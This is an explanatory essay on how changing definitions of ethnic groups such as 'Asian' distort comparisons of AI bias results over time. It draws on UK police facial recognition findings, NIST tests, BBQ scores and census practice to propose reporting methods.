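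An organisation that keeps an old list can compare its own figures over many years, and its staff don't have to ask millions of people again or guess at a new code. But combining the records with newer population figures can cause errors. If an analyst divided a pharmacy's count of "Asian" patients by the number of Asian residents in the 2021 census, the patient count would exclude Chinese people and the resident count would include them. With the national mix of groups, the resulting rate would be about 8% too low.

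### The official response

Ministers first learned of the bias in the Cognitec software in October 2024, according to a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it that October, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had heard about the problem only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

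The campaign group Liberty (2025) said that internal police documents showed forces had known about the bias for more than a year. It also said that police chiefs ignored the bias after forces complained about missing potential matches. On the test photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false positive but reduced the share of true matches found from 99.0% to 91.9%.

The Home Office acknowledged that, "in a limited set of circumstances", the software was more likely to include some demographic groups in its results by mistake. It said staff must check every possible match and look for other evidence before acting. It planned to test the replacement algorithm in early 2026, and asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to examine how police used these searches and whether the bias had affected anyone.

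The inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on Guardian coverage, quotes the report's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. These findings weaken the Home Office's assurance that human checks would catch the errors.

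Inspectors also found that staff had searched with blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces, unlike most photographs in the laboratory's test. They reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. "Ethnic minorities" is a broader category than either definition of "Asian", so this finding does not show how well the software performs for Chinese people.

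A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

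## Whether bias results can be compared over time

The National Physical Laboratory could compare Cognitec's software with Idemia's because it ran the same volunteers' photographs through both. Results from different years rarely offer that advantage. Four things can change the reported error rate for "Asian" people from one report to the next:

- The system makes more or fewer errors on the same cases.
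- The tester changes who counts as Asian.
- The mix of people within the group changes, although the definition stays the same.
- The test changes, with new photographs or questions, a new threshold or a new way of scoring.

Finding out whether the system has improved requires removing the effect of the other three. After a change of definition, this is usually impossible if the reports give only a total for "Asian", but often easy if they give results for the detailed groups or if the tester kept the old test items and can run the new system on them.

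### Splitting a change into rates and mix

Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates, which can rise because people are less healthy or because there are more old people. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two. As *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains, it divides the difference between two rates into a part due to different rates within each group and a part due to the different make-up of the populations:

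$$R_B - R_A = \sum_k \bar{w}_k\,(r_{k,B} - r_{k,A}) + \sum_k \bar{r}_k\,(w_{k,B} - w_{k,A})$$

The symbols are the same as in the weighted-average formula, with *A* for the first report and *B* for the second. A bar means the average of the values in the two reports. The first sum is the part due to rates, and the second is the part due to mix.

Suppose a company tests its passport system twice, on a group that includes only Indian and Chinese applicants. All the figures are invented.

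| Detailed group | Share, first test | Share, second test | Error rate, first test | Error rate, second test | Part due to rates (points) | Part due to mix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 90% | 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.375 | −0.525 |
| Chinese | 10% | 40% | 8.0% | 6.0% | −0.500 | +2.100 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 2.6% | 3.3% | −0.875 | +1.575 |

The Indian error rate fell by 0.5 points and the average Indian share was 75%, so the entry is −0.5 × 0.75 = −0.375 points. The other entries are calculated the same way. The reported error rate for "Asian" applicants rose by 0.7 points, even though the rate fell for both groups, because the second test had four times the share of Chinese applicants. In the last column, only the total is very informative, because one group's share can't shrink unless another's grows.

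This also happens in real data. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* reports that new cases rose by 24.58 per 100,000 people a year between 2005–2009 and 2020–2024. Higher rates within age groups added 43.91, but changes in the population's age structure took away 19.33 because children, who had the highest rates, had become a smaller part of the population.

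Kitagawa also gave a three-part version. In the passport example, applying the new error rates to the old mix gives a fall of 0.65 points, and applying the new mix to the old error rates gives a rise of 1.8. The remaining −0.45 is an interaction, which arises mainly because the Chinese share grew while the Chinese error rate was falling. The two-part version splits this interaction equally between the other two parts. A company could report its improvement as 0.65 or 0.875 points, and should say which method it used.

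*Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* points out that the method works for any rate that is a weighted average. The groups don't have to be ethnic. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* groups births by the mother's age and by whether she had one baby or more. In face recognition, the time between two photographs may matter as much as ethnicity. Grother and colleagues found in 2019 that software more often failed to match two police mugshots of the same person when that person was Asian than when they were White or Black. But they warned that this might be because the Asian people's photographs were taken further apart in time. Grouping the pairs by the number of years between photographs would help to test that.

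A tester can't use Kitagawa's formula to find out why the rates changed. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* makes this point about deaths, describing the split as arithmetic that does not identify a mechanism. In an AI test, the part due to rates includes any effects of a new model, blurrier photographs or a different threshold. To isolate the effect of the new model, the tester has to run the old and new models on the same items with the same settings.

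### What a broad total still reveals

Changing a category's definition is an extreme case of changing its mix, because a group's share of the category rises from zero or falls to zero. The formula requires that group's error rate in both reports, but the report that left the group out may not have one. The simplest solution is to leave the group out of the category in both reports when comparing them.

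That requires detailed results. With only a total *R* for a heading that includes group *c*, the rate for everyone else is

$$R_{\text{without}} = \frac{R - w_c r_c}{1 - w_c}$$

In the earlier passport example with census proportions, "Asian" applicants had an error rate of 2.84%, and 8.1% of them were Chinese. If the company published only those two numbers, the Chinese error rate could be anywhere from zero to 35%. At zero, the rate for the other "Asian" applicants would be 2.84 / 0.919, or 3.09%. At 35%, the system would have made all its errors on "Asian" applicants on Chinese ones, and the rate for the others would be zero.

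The company in that example investigates any group with an error rate above 2.5%. The range from 0 to 3.09% includes that limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the other Asian applicants were above it. (They were below it, at 2.4%.)

Even a wide range allows some comparisons. If the next report left out Chinese applicants and gave a rate of 3.3%, the system must have done worse on the remaining groups combined, apart from sampling error. If the rate was 2.2%, the system might have improved or got worse. Outside evidence can narrow the range. For instance, if the company knew that the earlier rate for Chinese applicants was at most 10%, the earlier rate for the other groups combined would be at least 2.2%.

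Adding a missing group is much harder than removing one. If the company had published only the 2.4% for applicants other than Chinese, the rate with Chinese applicants included could be anywhere from 2.2% to 10.3%, because the old total doesn't limit how many errors there could be among the people it left out. If a report doesn't give the group's share, as with Chinese volunteers in the 2025 police test, even a limit like the 3.09% one can't be calculated.

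### US face recognition tests since 2017

NIST has one of the longest public records of demographic differences in an AI technology, face recognition. NIST (2017) already reported errors by country of birth in its tests of one-to-one software, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The testing programme, then called the Face Recognition Vendor Test, is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The groups it reports have depended mostly on what information came with the photographs.

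| Test | Photographs | Groups | Where Asian people appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, 2019 | Police mugshots | Race label | "Asian" |
| One-to-one, 2019 | Immigration applications | 24 countries of birth in seven regions | East Asia and South Asia |
| Database search, 2019 | Police mugshots | Race label and sex | "Asian" |
| One-to-one, March 2025 | High-quality portraits | Five regions of birth, sex and age | East Asia and South Asia |
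| Database search, December 2025 | Immigration applications and border crossings | Four regions of birth and sex | East Asia and South Asia |
| One-to-one, June 2026 | Immigration applications | 22 countries of birth | Each country |

The titles do not reliably identify the groups. NIST's *Cross-race and sex false match rates in worldwide application images* (2019), for example, shows rates by country.

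#### Race labels and birthplaces

The "Asian" mugshots and the East Asian application photographs can't form one series, even though both come from 2019. A person of Indian descent born in Chicago could be "Asian" in the mugshots but would not appear in the application results, because the researchers grouped those by birthplace and excluded countries with a lot of long-distance immigration. The groups with the highest false positive rates also differed. In the mugshots, Grother and colleagues found the highest rates among American Indians, with raised rates for Asian and African American people. In the application photographs, the highest rates were for people from East Asia and from East and West Africa.

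The database searches have a similar break. NIST (2019) searched for Asian, Black and White men and women in databases of 1.6 million or 12 million people. The December 2025 results group people by region of birth and use a database of about 350,000 people. The make-up of the database affects these results, so NIST recommends them for comparing algorithms on that database and warns against applying them to others. The mix of people in the searches matters less because it affects only how precise each group's rate is.

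#### Two definitions in use at once

The one-to-one results are the easiest to follow over time because they are available for individual countries. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) presents a chart for one algorithm, innovatrics_011, that uses the same regional groupings as in 2019. NIST's current groupings for database searches, which leave out Iran, Iraq, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, have therefore not fully replaced the older ones.

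The effect of the choice on a result can be calculated from Grother's country figures. The table gives false matches per 100,000 comparisons between two men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, with each country weighted equally.

| Grouping | South Asia | East Asia | Ratio, East to South |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one tests: four South Asian countries, six East Asian | 18.0 | 38.5 | 2.1 |
| Database searches: India and Pakistan; China, Japan and Korea | 23.0 | 29.9 | 1.3 |

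The software, photographs and men are the same in both rows. Yet if NIST had published only the first row one year and only the second the next, the disparity between East and South Asians would have seemed to shrink by more than a third. The second row is incomplete because the chart has no figures for Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Myanmar, Nepal or Taiwan.

This is one calculation for one algorithm. No published study appears to have measured how much changes in group definitions have distorted AI bias results in general.

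Anyone repeating the exercise should match countries by name, not by region number, because the region containing India is number 6 on one chart and number 7 on another in the same set of slides.

#### Thresholds and summary scores

Even results for the same country can mislead if the threshold has changed. Scoring scales differ between companies, and NIST cautions that they often differ between versions of one company's algorithm. A threshold of 0.8 may be strict in one version and lax in the next. NIST still sets thresholds for its one-to-one table as it did in 2019, by fixing the overall false match rate and applying the same threshold to every group.

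Some researchers instead reset the threshold for each group so that the false positive rate stays fixed, and report only the false negatives. Grother and colleagues object that this hides differences in false positives, which are usually much larger than differences in false negatives. Real systems nearly always use one threshold for everybody. If a series of evaluations switched from a single threshold to separate ones, a large disparity could disappear from the results without any change to the software.

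Since 2019 NIST has also added scores that summarise the differences between groups in one number. One divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If the rates per 100,000 were 1 for Eastern Europe, 4 for South Asia and 16 for East Asia, the geometric mean would be 4 and the score would also be 4. If a tester replaced the two Asian groups with one that had a rate of 10, the score would fall to about 3.2. Such scores can be compared only if the list of groups stays the same, even though they appear not to depend on group labels.

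#### The 2026 updates

Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that different algorithms now lead NIST's one-to-one benchmarks, while differences between demographic groups remain. This is good evidence that the problem persists across the industry, but weaker evidence about any one system. If different companies lead in two editions, comparing the leaders' results for East Asians shows what the best available product can do, but not whether either company has improved its own product.

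Following one developer avoids this. Grother charts algorithms that Rank One Computing submitted between 2017 and 2026, and describes the gains in accuracy as broad and durable. The chart shows the rate of wrong rejections for everyone combined. A similar chart for people born in China or India would show changes in bias more directly, and NIST already tests by country of birth.

The set of systems is changing as well. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to the database search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026). If weaker algorithms also have larger disparities, excluding them will reduce the average disparity among new entrants even if no developer improves anything. The average would change because the mix of algorithms changed, as it can when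 the mix of people changes. Grother and colleagues decline to average across algorithms, and compare doing so to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami.

### Bias scores for language models

Language models are easier to retest than face recognition systems in one respect, because anyone can keep a set of questions and give it to every new model. BBQ's questions have been public since 2021. Two models that answer the same questions, with the same instructions and scoring, can be compared even if they were released years apart. The comparison covers only the people in the questions, so a lower race score doesn't show whether bias against South Asians has changed, because the race questions leave them out. Newer models may also have been trained on the questions, which could improve their scores without changing how they behave elsewhere.

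For questions whose text doesn't contain the answer, BBQ's bias score is the average of +1 for each stereotyped answer, −1 for each answer against the stereotype, and 0 for each "unknown". Because the score is an average, Kitagawa's method works on it, with kinds of bias in place of ethnic groups. Suppose a model scores 2% on questions about race and 10% on questions about age. Its overall score is 6% if there are equal numbers of each, but 4% if three-quarters of the questions are about race. A different mix of questions can therefore change the overall score as much as a real improvement in the model would.

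A newer model can also get a lower score even if it is more likely to follow the stereotype when it picks someone. The model in the earlier example scored 20%, and 75% of its guesses matched the stereotype. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a newer model answers "unknown" 95 times, follows the stereotype four times and goes against it once. Its score is 3%, a large improvement, but 80% of its guesses match the stereotype. With only five guesses, that rise from 75% could easily be chance.

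#### System cards

Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2025, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 gave BBQ accuracy, while Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 gave both accuracy and bias scores. A bias score can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each correctly answer "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions. If one follows the stereotype in all ten of its errors, its bias score is 10%, while if the other follows it in five, its score is zero.

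Both cards gave only overall figures, with no separate ones for Asian people. Successive cards from one company can therefore show whether its models improve on the benchmark as a whole, if the company keeps the questions, instructions and scoring the same. To track bias against Asian people, a reader would need each card to give the score on questions about them and the number of those questions. If a company drops BBQ or switches to a private test, the series ends unless somebody runs the old questions on the new model.

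#### Versions for other countries

Researchers have rebuilt BBQ for several languages and countries. Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable, but some versions share questions. The Korean version, KoBBQ, keeps some of the original questions, changes the target group in others, drops those that don't fit Korean society and adds new ones.

The questions that the Korean version carries over from the American test are the best ones for comparing the two. Differences in the results could still come from the model's command of Korean, so a tester should first check that the model answers equally well in both languages when the text contains the answer. Questions with a new target group measure a different bias, even if the wording is otherwise the same. Results for successive models on one country's version can be compared under the same conditions as results on the original test.

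A British version would face the same problem as the Office for National Statistics in 2011. If it replaced "Wang" with "Patel" but kept the label "Asian", scores before and after the change would refer to different people. A tester could measure the break by double coding, which here means testing the same model with both sets of names. Unlike a census population, the old questions stay the same, so the tester could do this years after the change, as long as someone had kept the questions and the model was still available.

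## What AI developers could take from census practice, and where the comparison fails

A census office can't rerun an old census, so its statisticians have had to find other ways to keep figures comparable. AI developers could use many of the same methods, often with less effort. Few writers on AI have drawn on census methods for this, so the pairings in the table are an argument from analogy, not established advice.

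| Practice | What census statisticians do | What a developer would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the finest labels | Publish a count for each tick-box | Store "Korean" or "Indian" with each test item and build "Asian" from them | Larger test sets, more sensitive data |
| Publish the code list and its source | List which write-ins belong to which group | List every label under "Asian", with who assigned it and when | Little for new data; often impossible for old data |
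| Number the classification | Refer to "2001 groups" or "2011 groups" | Write "Asian, version 2", with a new number whenever a label moves | Almost nothing |
| Report under both definitions | Add up the tick-boxes both ways | Print both totals when the definition changes | An extra row, and some risk of confusion |
| Rerun an older model | Put the old and new questions to the same people | Test last year's model on this year's groups | Computing time, and keeping the old model usable |
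| State which comparisons are safe | Tell users which groups to compare | Put the advice next to the figures | Some past claims of progress may fall |
| Consult the people described | Run consultations, interviews and trials | Discuss the labels with members of each group | Months of work, and people may disagree |

The easiest of these to adopt is the version number, which would have helped census users too. England's census used the heading "Asian or Asian British" in both 2001 and 2021, but only the 2021 heading included Chinese people. Advice on which comparisons are safe also has to stay with the numbers. The warning about the Chinese tick box disappeared from the government's ethnicity website when staff updated the page.

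Not knowing how people were assigned to racial groups can weaken even a well-known result. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones. The race labels came from a sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. The office's categories were close to those in the US census, but they treated Hispanic as a race and had no group for Pacific Islanders. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had classified people, and he didn't know. The labels could have come from the defendants, from other records or from an officer judging by appearance.

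Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recommend attaching a note to every racial label recording who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances. They regard a label as the record of an event, not a fact about the person. Most census tables don't meet this standard, since a published count doesn't show which answers were given by a relative or filled in by the census office's software.

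Consultation takes the most time and effort. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes STANDING Together, an international project that spent almost two years agreeing on how to document health data for AI. A committee of 12 patients and members of the public met every quarter, and 34 advisers from 14 countries commented on matters such as whether ideas of race and ethnicity carried over to other cultures. A small company could not do this for each test, but it could reuse a list of groups that someone else has consulted on, provided it names the list and checks that the list suits the test.

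### A sample report

Suppose a company tests its passport system every year. Last year its "Asian" category covered Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and other Asian people. This year the company adds Chinese people to the category and also uses a new model. The details and results below are invented, except for the weights, which come from the 2021 census.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of genuine applicants whom the system wrongly rejects |
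| Classification | "Asian", version 2. Version 1 left out Chinese people |
| Source of the list | Census of England, 2021 |
| Source of the labels | Volunteers chose their own box, March 2026 |
| Weights for the totals | Each group's share of the heading in England and Wales, 2021 |
| Threshold | Set for each model so that 1 impostor in 10,000 gets through |
| Safe comparisons | The old and new models within any one row |
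| Unsafe comparison | A version 1 total with a version 2 total |

The company runs both models on the same people.

| Group | People tested | Old model | New model | 95% interval, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 500 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Indian | 500 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Pakistani | 500 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| Bangladeshi | 500 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
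| Other Asian | 500 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.8% to 4.9% |
| Chinese | 500 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| "Asian", version 1 | 2,000 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% to 1.9% |
| "Asian", version 2 | 2,500 | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% to 2.3% |

Without the extra rows and columns, a reader would see only last year's 2.4% and this year's 1.8%, and would conclude that the improvement was 0.6 points. The real improvement was 1.0 points under version 1 and 1.1 under version 2 (calculated before rounding).

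The ratio of the Asian rate to the White rate rose from 1.2 to 1.4 under version 1 and from 1.4 to 1.8 under version 2, because the White rate halved and the Asian rate fell by less. Comparing the two headline figures would give a rise from 1.2 to 1.8. Mixing the definitions would therefore understate the company's progress in reducing errors and overstate the growth in the relative disparity.

Testing both models on the same people also lets the company count how many errors the new model corrected and how many new ones it made. The strength of the evidence for improvement depends on both counts. The number of Chinese volunteers wrongly rejected fell from 40 to 30. If the 30 were all among the original 40, the new model corrected ten errors and made no new ones. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time. If the new model instead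 corrected 25 errors and made 15 new ones, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The company should therefore also publish how many people only the old model rejected and how many only the new model rejected.

### What existing reporting rules require

Developers already have templates for this kind of documentation in model cards, which describe models, and datasheets, which describe datasets. Hanna and colleagues credit guidelines for reporting on models with drawing attention to results by group, but add that these results depend heavily on which categories the tester chose and how the tester measured them. Alderman and colleagues took many of their items from *Datasheets for Datasets* and from Healthsheet, a version for medical data.

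Their final list has 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Several closely match census practice. Builders should explain which groups they describe and how they sorted people into them. They should say whether they merged or recoded any answers, and ideally supply the original answers. They should also report how many people are recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". Users should choose the groups of interest before testing, preferably after talking to people with relevant experience, and publish results for each group with a measure of uncertainty.

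The recommendations cover changes of definition less fully. Under these recommendations, builders should describe changes over time in the population, in medical practice or in how staff collected the data. The examples include longer life expectancy and the move from paper to electronic records, but not a new list of ethnic groups. None of the recommendations is to report results under both an old and a new definition, or to rerun an earlier model.

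The project consulted widely, with 194 people from 25 countries voting in the first round, but the voting screened out little. The organisers would drop an item from the online rounds only if at least 75% of voters wanted it removed, and no item reached that threshold. A smaller meeting later removed three. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have accepted most items because they were tired. The result is good evidence that many kinds of expert find these rules acceptable, but not yet that following them makes AI fairer.

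Face recognition has a formal international standard, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024). To claim conformity, testers must name the demographic variables they are studying, divide each into defined groups and link each person tested to a group. Their test plan must also state how they will measure each variable. Collecting the group labels at the same time as the photographs is recommended but not required.

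The ISO/IEC standard sets no limit on how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and leaves that to regulators and buyers. It allows testers to express the gap as a difference or a ratio. Its general requirements don't prescribe a list of ethnic groups, so two tests could both conform and define "Asian" differently. A test might not use ethnic groups at all. Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias* describes a commercial service based on the standard that concentrates on age, gender and skin tone. The standard may soon change. According to the German standards institute DIN, work on a revision began in January 2025, less than four months after publication.

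| Rules | Who has to follow them | Must testers define the groups? | Must they say how they assigned people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together, for health data | Nobody, unless a funder or regulator insists | Yes, with reasons | Yes |
| The biometrics standard | Testers who claim to conform | Yes | Yes, in the test plan |
| The UK's harmonised ethnicity standard | Recommended for official surveys | The standard supplies the groups | People choose for themselves |
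| New York's Local Law 144 | Employers using certain hiring tools | The law supplies the groups | Applicants usually report their own |

Some of the UK standard's advice on presenting figures would suit a bias report, though the standard is for surveys. When a table combines answers from UK nations that asked different questions, the Government Statistical Service recommends footnotes explaining the differences. It also says surveys should tell people how their written answers will be processed. Most volunteers in face datasets are not told that much about their labels.

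### When nobody chose the label

A census asks people who they are, while many AI tests sort faces, names or words. Most of the practices above still apply to these tests because they concern how to record and compare groups, and they matter more when the people described had no say in their classification. Someone who ticks "Chinese" at least knows what they meant. When a paid worker labels a face "Asian", the label has no meaning beyond the instructions the worker followed, so the dataset's builder has to publish those instructions.

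The comparison fails for some test material. If a test question mentions only "an Asian man", the developer has no more specific label to keep, and getting separate results requires writing new questions, such as one about a Korean man and one about an Indian man. Survey staff also check how reliable a census question is by asking people for a second answer, which isn't possible with an invented person. The nearest substitute is to have other people label the same names or faces and measure how often they agree.

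ISO/IEC advises against inferring a person's group from the image being tested, because a distortion in the image could affect both the group label and the matching score. For example, if a program guesses ethnicity partly from face width, a lens that stretches some faces could create an apparent link between ethnicity and errors that the lens caused. Testers who have no other source of labels must document any such effects.

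An onlooker's label can still be better than self-identification for studying discrimination based on looks. Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring race in more than one way where possible, and cite a comparison in which five measures of race each produced a different account of social inequality. Onlookers could judge the person's appearance without the lens problem by using a second photograph that the software never sees.

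### Models that cross borders

A census serves one country, so it can use words as people there understand them. But a language model may have users in a hundred countries, and no single meaning of "Asian" would suit them all.

Detailed labels solve part of this problem. A developer with separate results for Indian, Chinese, Filipino and Japanese people can combine them under the British "Asian" heading for a British buyer, and under another country's heading elsewhere. UK statisticians already do something similar when they combine the four nations' figures.

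No list of groups is detailed enough for the whole world. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some places tribe or caste matters more to health than race or ethnicity. A test that reports one figure for "Indian" people may be enough for a hospital in Leicester but would hide differences between castes in India. Benthall and Haynes also note that someone of European descent from Latin America becomes "Hispanic" on moving to the United States. A developer therefore has to choose groups for each main market and say which markets the test does not cover. This costs more than running one test, and a small developer may be able to afford it for only one or two countries.

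### Privacy and small groups

Detailed ethnicity data can expose people. UK data protection law treats ethnic origin as "special category" data, which organisations may use only under specific conditions. One condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 allows them to use it to check whether groups are treated equally. This condition doesn't cover decisions about a particular person, and anyone can write to an organisation to stop it using their data for this purpose. A developer could rely on the condition to test a hiring tool for bias, but not to adjust one applicant's score.

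The law also gives some organisations a reason to want these figures. Under the Equality Act 2010, race includes ethnic or national origins, colour and nationality, so a Chinese applicant has the same protection whether or not a census form puts Chinese people under "Asian". Public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. A police force or hospital that sees only a broad Asian figure may miss a problem affecting a group the Act protects.

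Most readers need only error rates, not anyone's personal record. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing group totals when individual data could identify or endanger people.

But reporting under both definitions creates a privacy risk. Suppose a small test finds 4 errors among 90 people under the old definition of "Asian" and 6 errors among 93 people under the new one, which adds Chinese people. Subtracting the old figures from the new ones reveals that the system failed on two of the three Chinese volunteers, and anyone who knows who took part could make a good guess at which two. The company should either withhold one of the totals and say why, or recruit more Chinese volunteers. Recruiting is better if the company can afford it, because an error rate based on three people is nearly useless.

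### Do the categories harden the divisions they measure?

Benthall and Haynes raise a deeper objection, that racial categories are unfair in themselves. In their account, American institutions sorted people into races to rank them, then separated the races in housing, schools and work. The separation produced unequal lives, and the inequality made the categories seem natural. A system that ignores race will learn and repeat this inequality, but one that uses racial labels, even to correct unfairness, helps preserve the categories.

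Their way out is to let a program find segregated groups without telling it anyone's race. For neighbourhoods, it would work like this:

1. Describe each person by yes-or-no facts about appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the facts for everyone in each neighbourhood, and rescale the totals so that large neighbourhoods don't dominate.
3. Find the mix of facts that varies most between neighbourhoods. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
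4. Give each person a score on that mix, and split people into two groups at a cut-off.
5. Use those groups in place of racial ones when testing for fairness.

The score in step 4 is a weighted sum:

$$s_j = \sum_f v_f\,x_{jf}$$

Here *x<sub>jf</sub>* is 1 if fact *f* is true of person *j* and 0 if not, and *v<sub>f</sub>* is the weight of that fact in the mix. Suppose the program gives a weight of 0.8 to having parents born abroad and 0.6 to having a low income, with a cut-off of 0.7. Someone with foreign-born parents and a good income scores 0.8 and falls in the segregated group, while someone with a low income and British-born parents scores 0.6 and does not.

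A second version uses friendships or other social ties instead of neighbourhoods. Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested either version. They accept that the groups might not resemble any recognised race, and that critics could then say the method fails to address racial inequality. They would still welcome such groups, which might reveal discrimination that no official category covers.

Hanna and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but oppose replacing race with groups found from housing patterns. They argue that race may be a social invention, but people still act on it, so replacing it with something similar evades the problem. Groups based on housing may also have little relevance to courts, schools or jobs. People will interpret the new groups as races whatever the designers intend, as many customers of ancestry-testing companies do with their results.

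A case in Benthall and Haynes's paper supports this last point. Facebook once let advertisers target Americans by "ethnic affinity", including an Asian American group. It inferred affinity from the pages and posts users engaged with, rather than asking their race. Facebook insisted that affinity was different from race, but ProPublica found that advertisers could use it to keep Asian, Black and Hispanic people from seeing housing advertisements.

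The method would also make results harder to compare over time, because its groups are designed to adapt as a population changes, which Benthall and Haynes count as a strength. If next year's program swapped the two weights, to 0.6 for foreign-born parents and 0.8 for low income, the two people in the example would trade places, although nothing about either of them had changed. A developer could measure this category drift by sorting the same people with both years' weights, just as with a change in census headings, but would have to do so every time the weights changed.

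Hanna and colleagues would keep racial categories but use them more carefully, stating the choice and the reasons for it, and starting from the experience of the people most affected. They also want researchers to consider whether to begin with a comparison by race at all. They cite a review of predictive policing in 13 American jurisdictions. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. That would be a serious problem even if the software's error rates were the same for Black, white and Asian people.

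Their position seems stronger for a developer who wants to track bias over time, because the word "Asian" already affects how people treat each other and a test has to be able to detect that. The objection about hardening still has some force, because the more often developers report on "Asian" people as one group, the more natural that group will look. Developers make this less likely when they publish the detailed results next to the total, with a version number to show that somebody chose the definition.

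### Official lists and politics

Governments are not neutral authorities on who is Asian. Benthall and Haynes recall two American court cases from the 1920s, when only white or Black immigrants could become citizens. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was "clearly of a race which is not Caucasian". A year later it ruled against Bhagat Singh Thind, a Sikh from Punjab, on the incompatible ground that he was not white even if he was Caucasian.

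British categories have a gentler history, but they also reflect pressure and bargaining. Scotland's government reviewed its ethnic categories after communities complained about the 2001 census form, and amended the new list for the 2011 census after members of the Scottish Parliament debated it. Irish Travellers have their own category in Northern Ireland's version of the harmonised standard because a 1997 anti-discrimination law names them as a racial group, while in England they come under "White". Well-organised groups are also more likely to get a category than people with no one to campaign for them.

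A developer who copies a census list therefore also copies the political choices behind it. Developers who draw up their own lists make such choices too, but the public can seldom see them. The Office for National Statistics publishes the requests it receives for new boxes, the scores it gives them and its reasons for refusing. Someone who thinks Filipinos should have had a box can read why they didn't get one, and try again before the next census. The makers of a face dataset who merge Filipinos into "Asian" usually leave no such record, and people in the photographs may never learn there was a decision to challenge.
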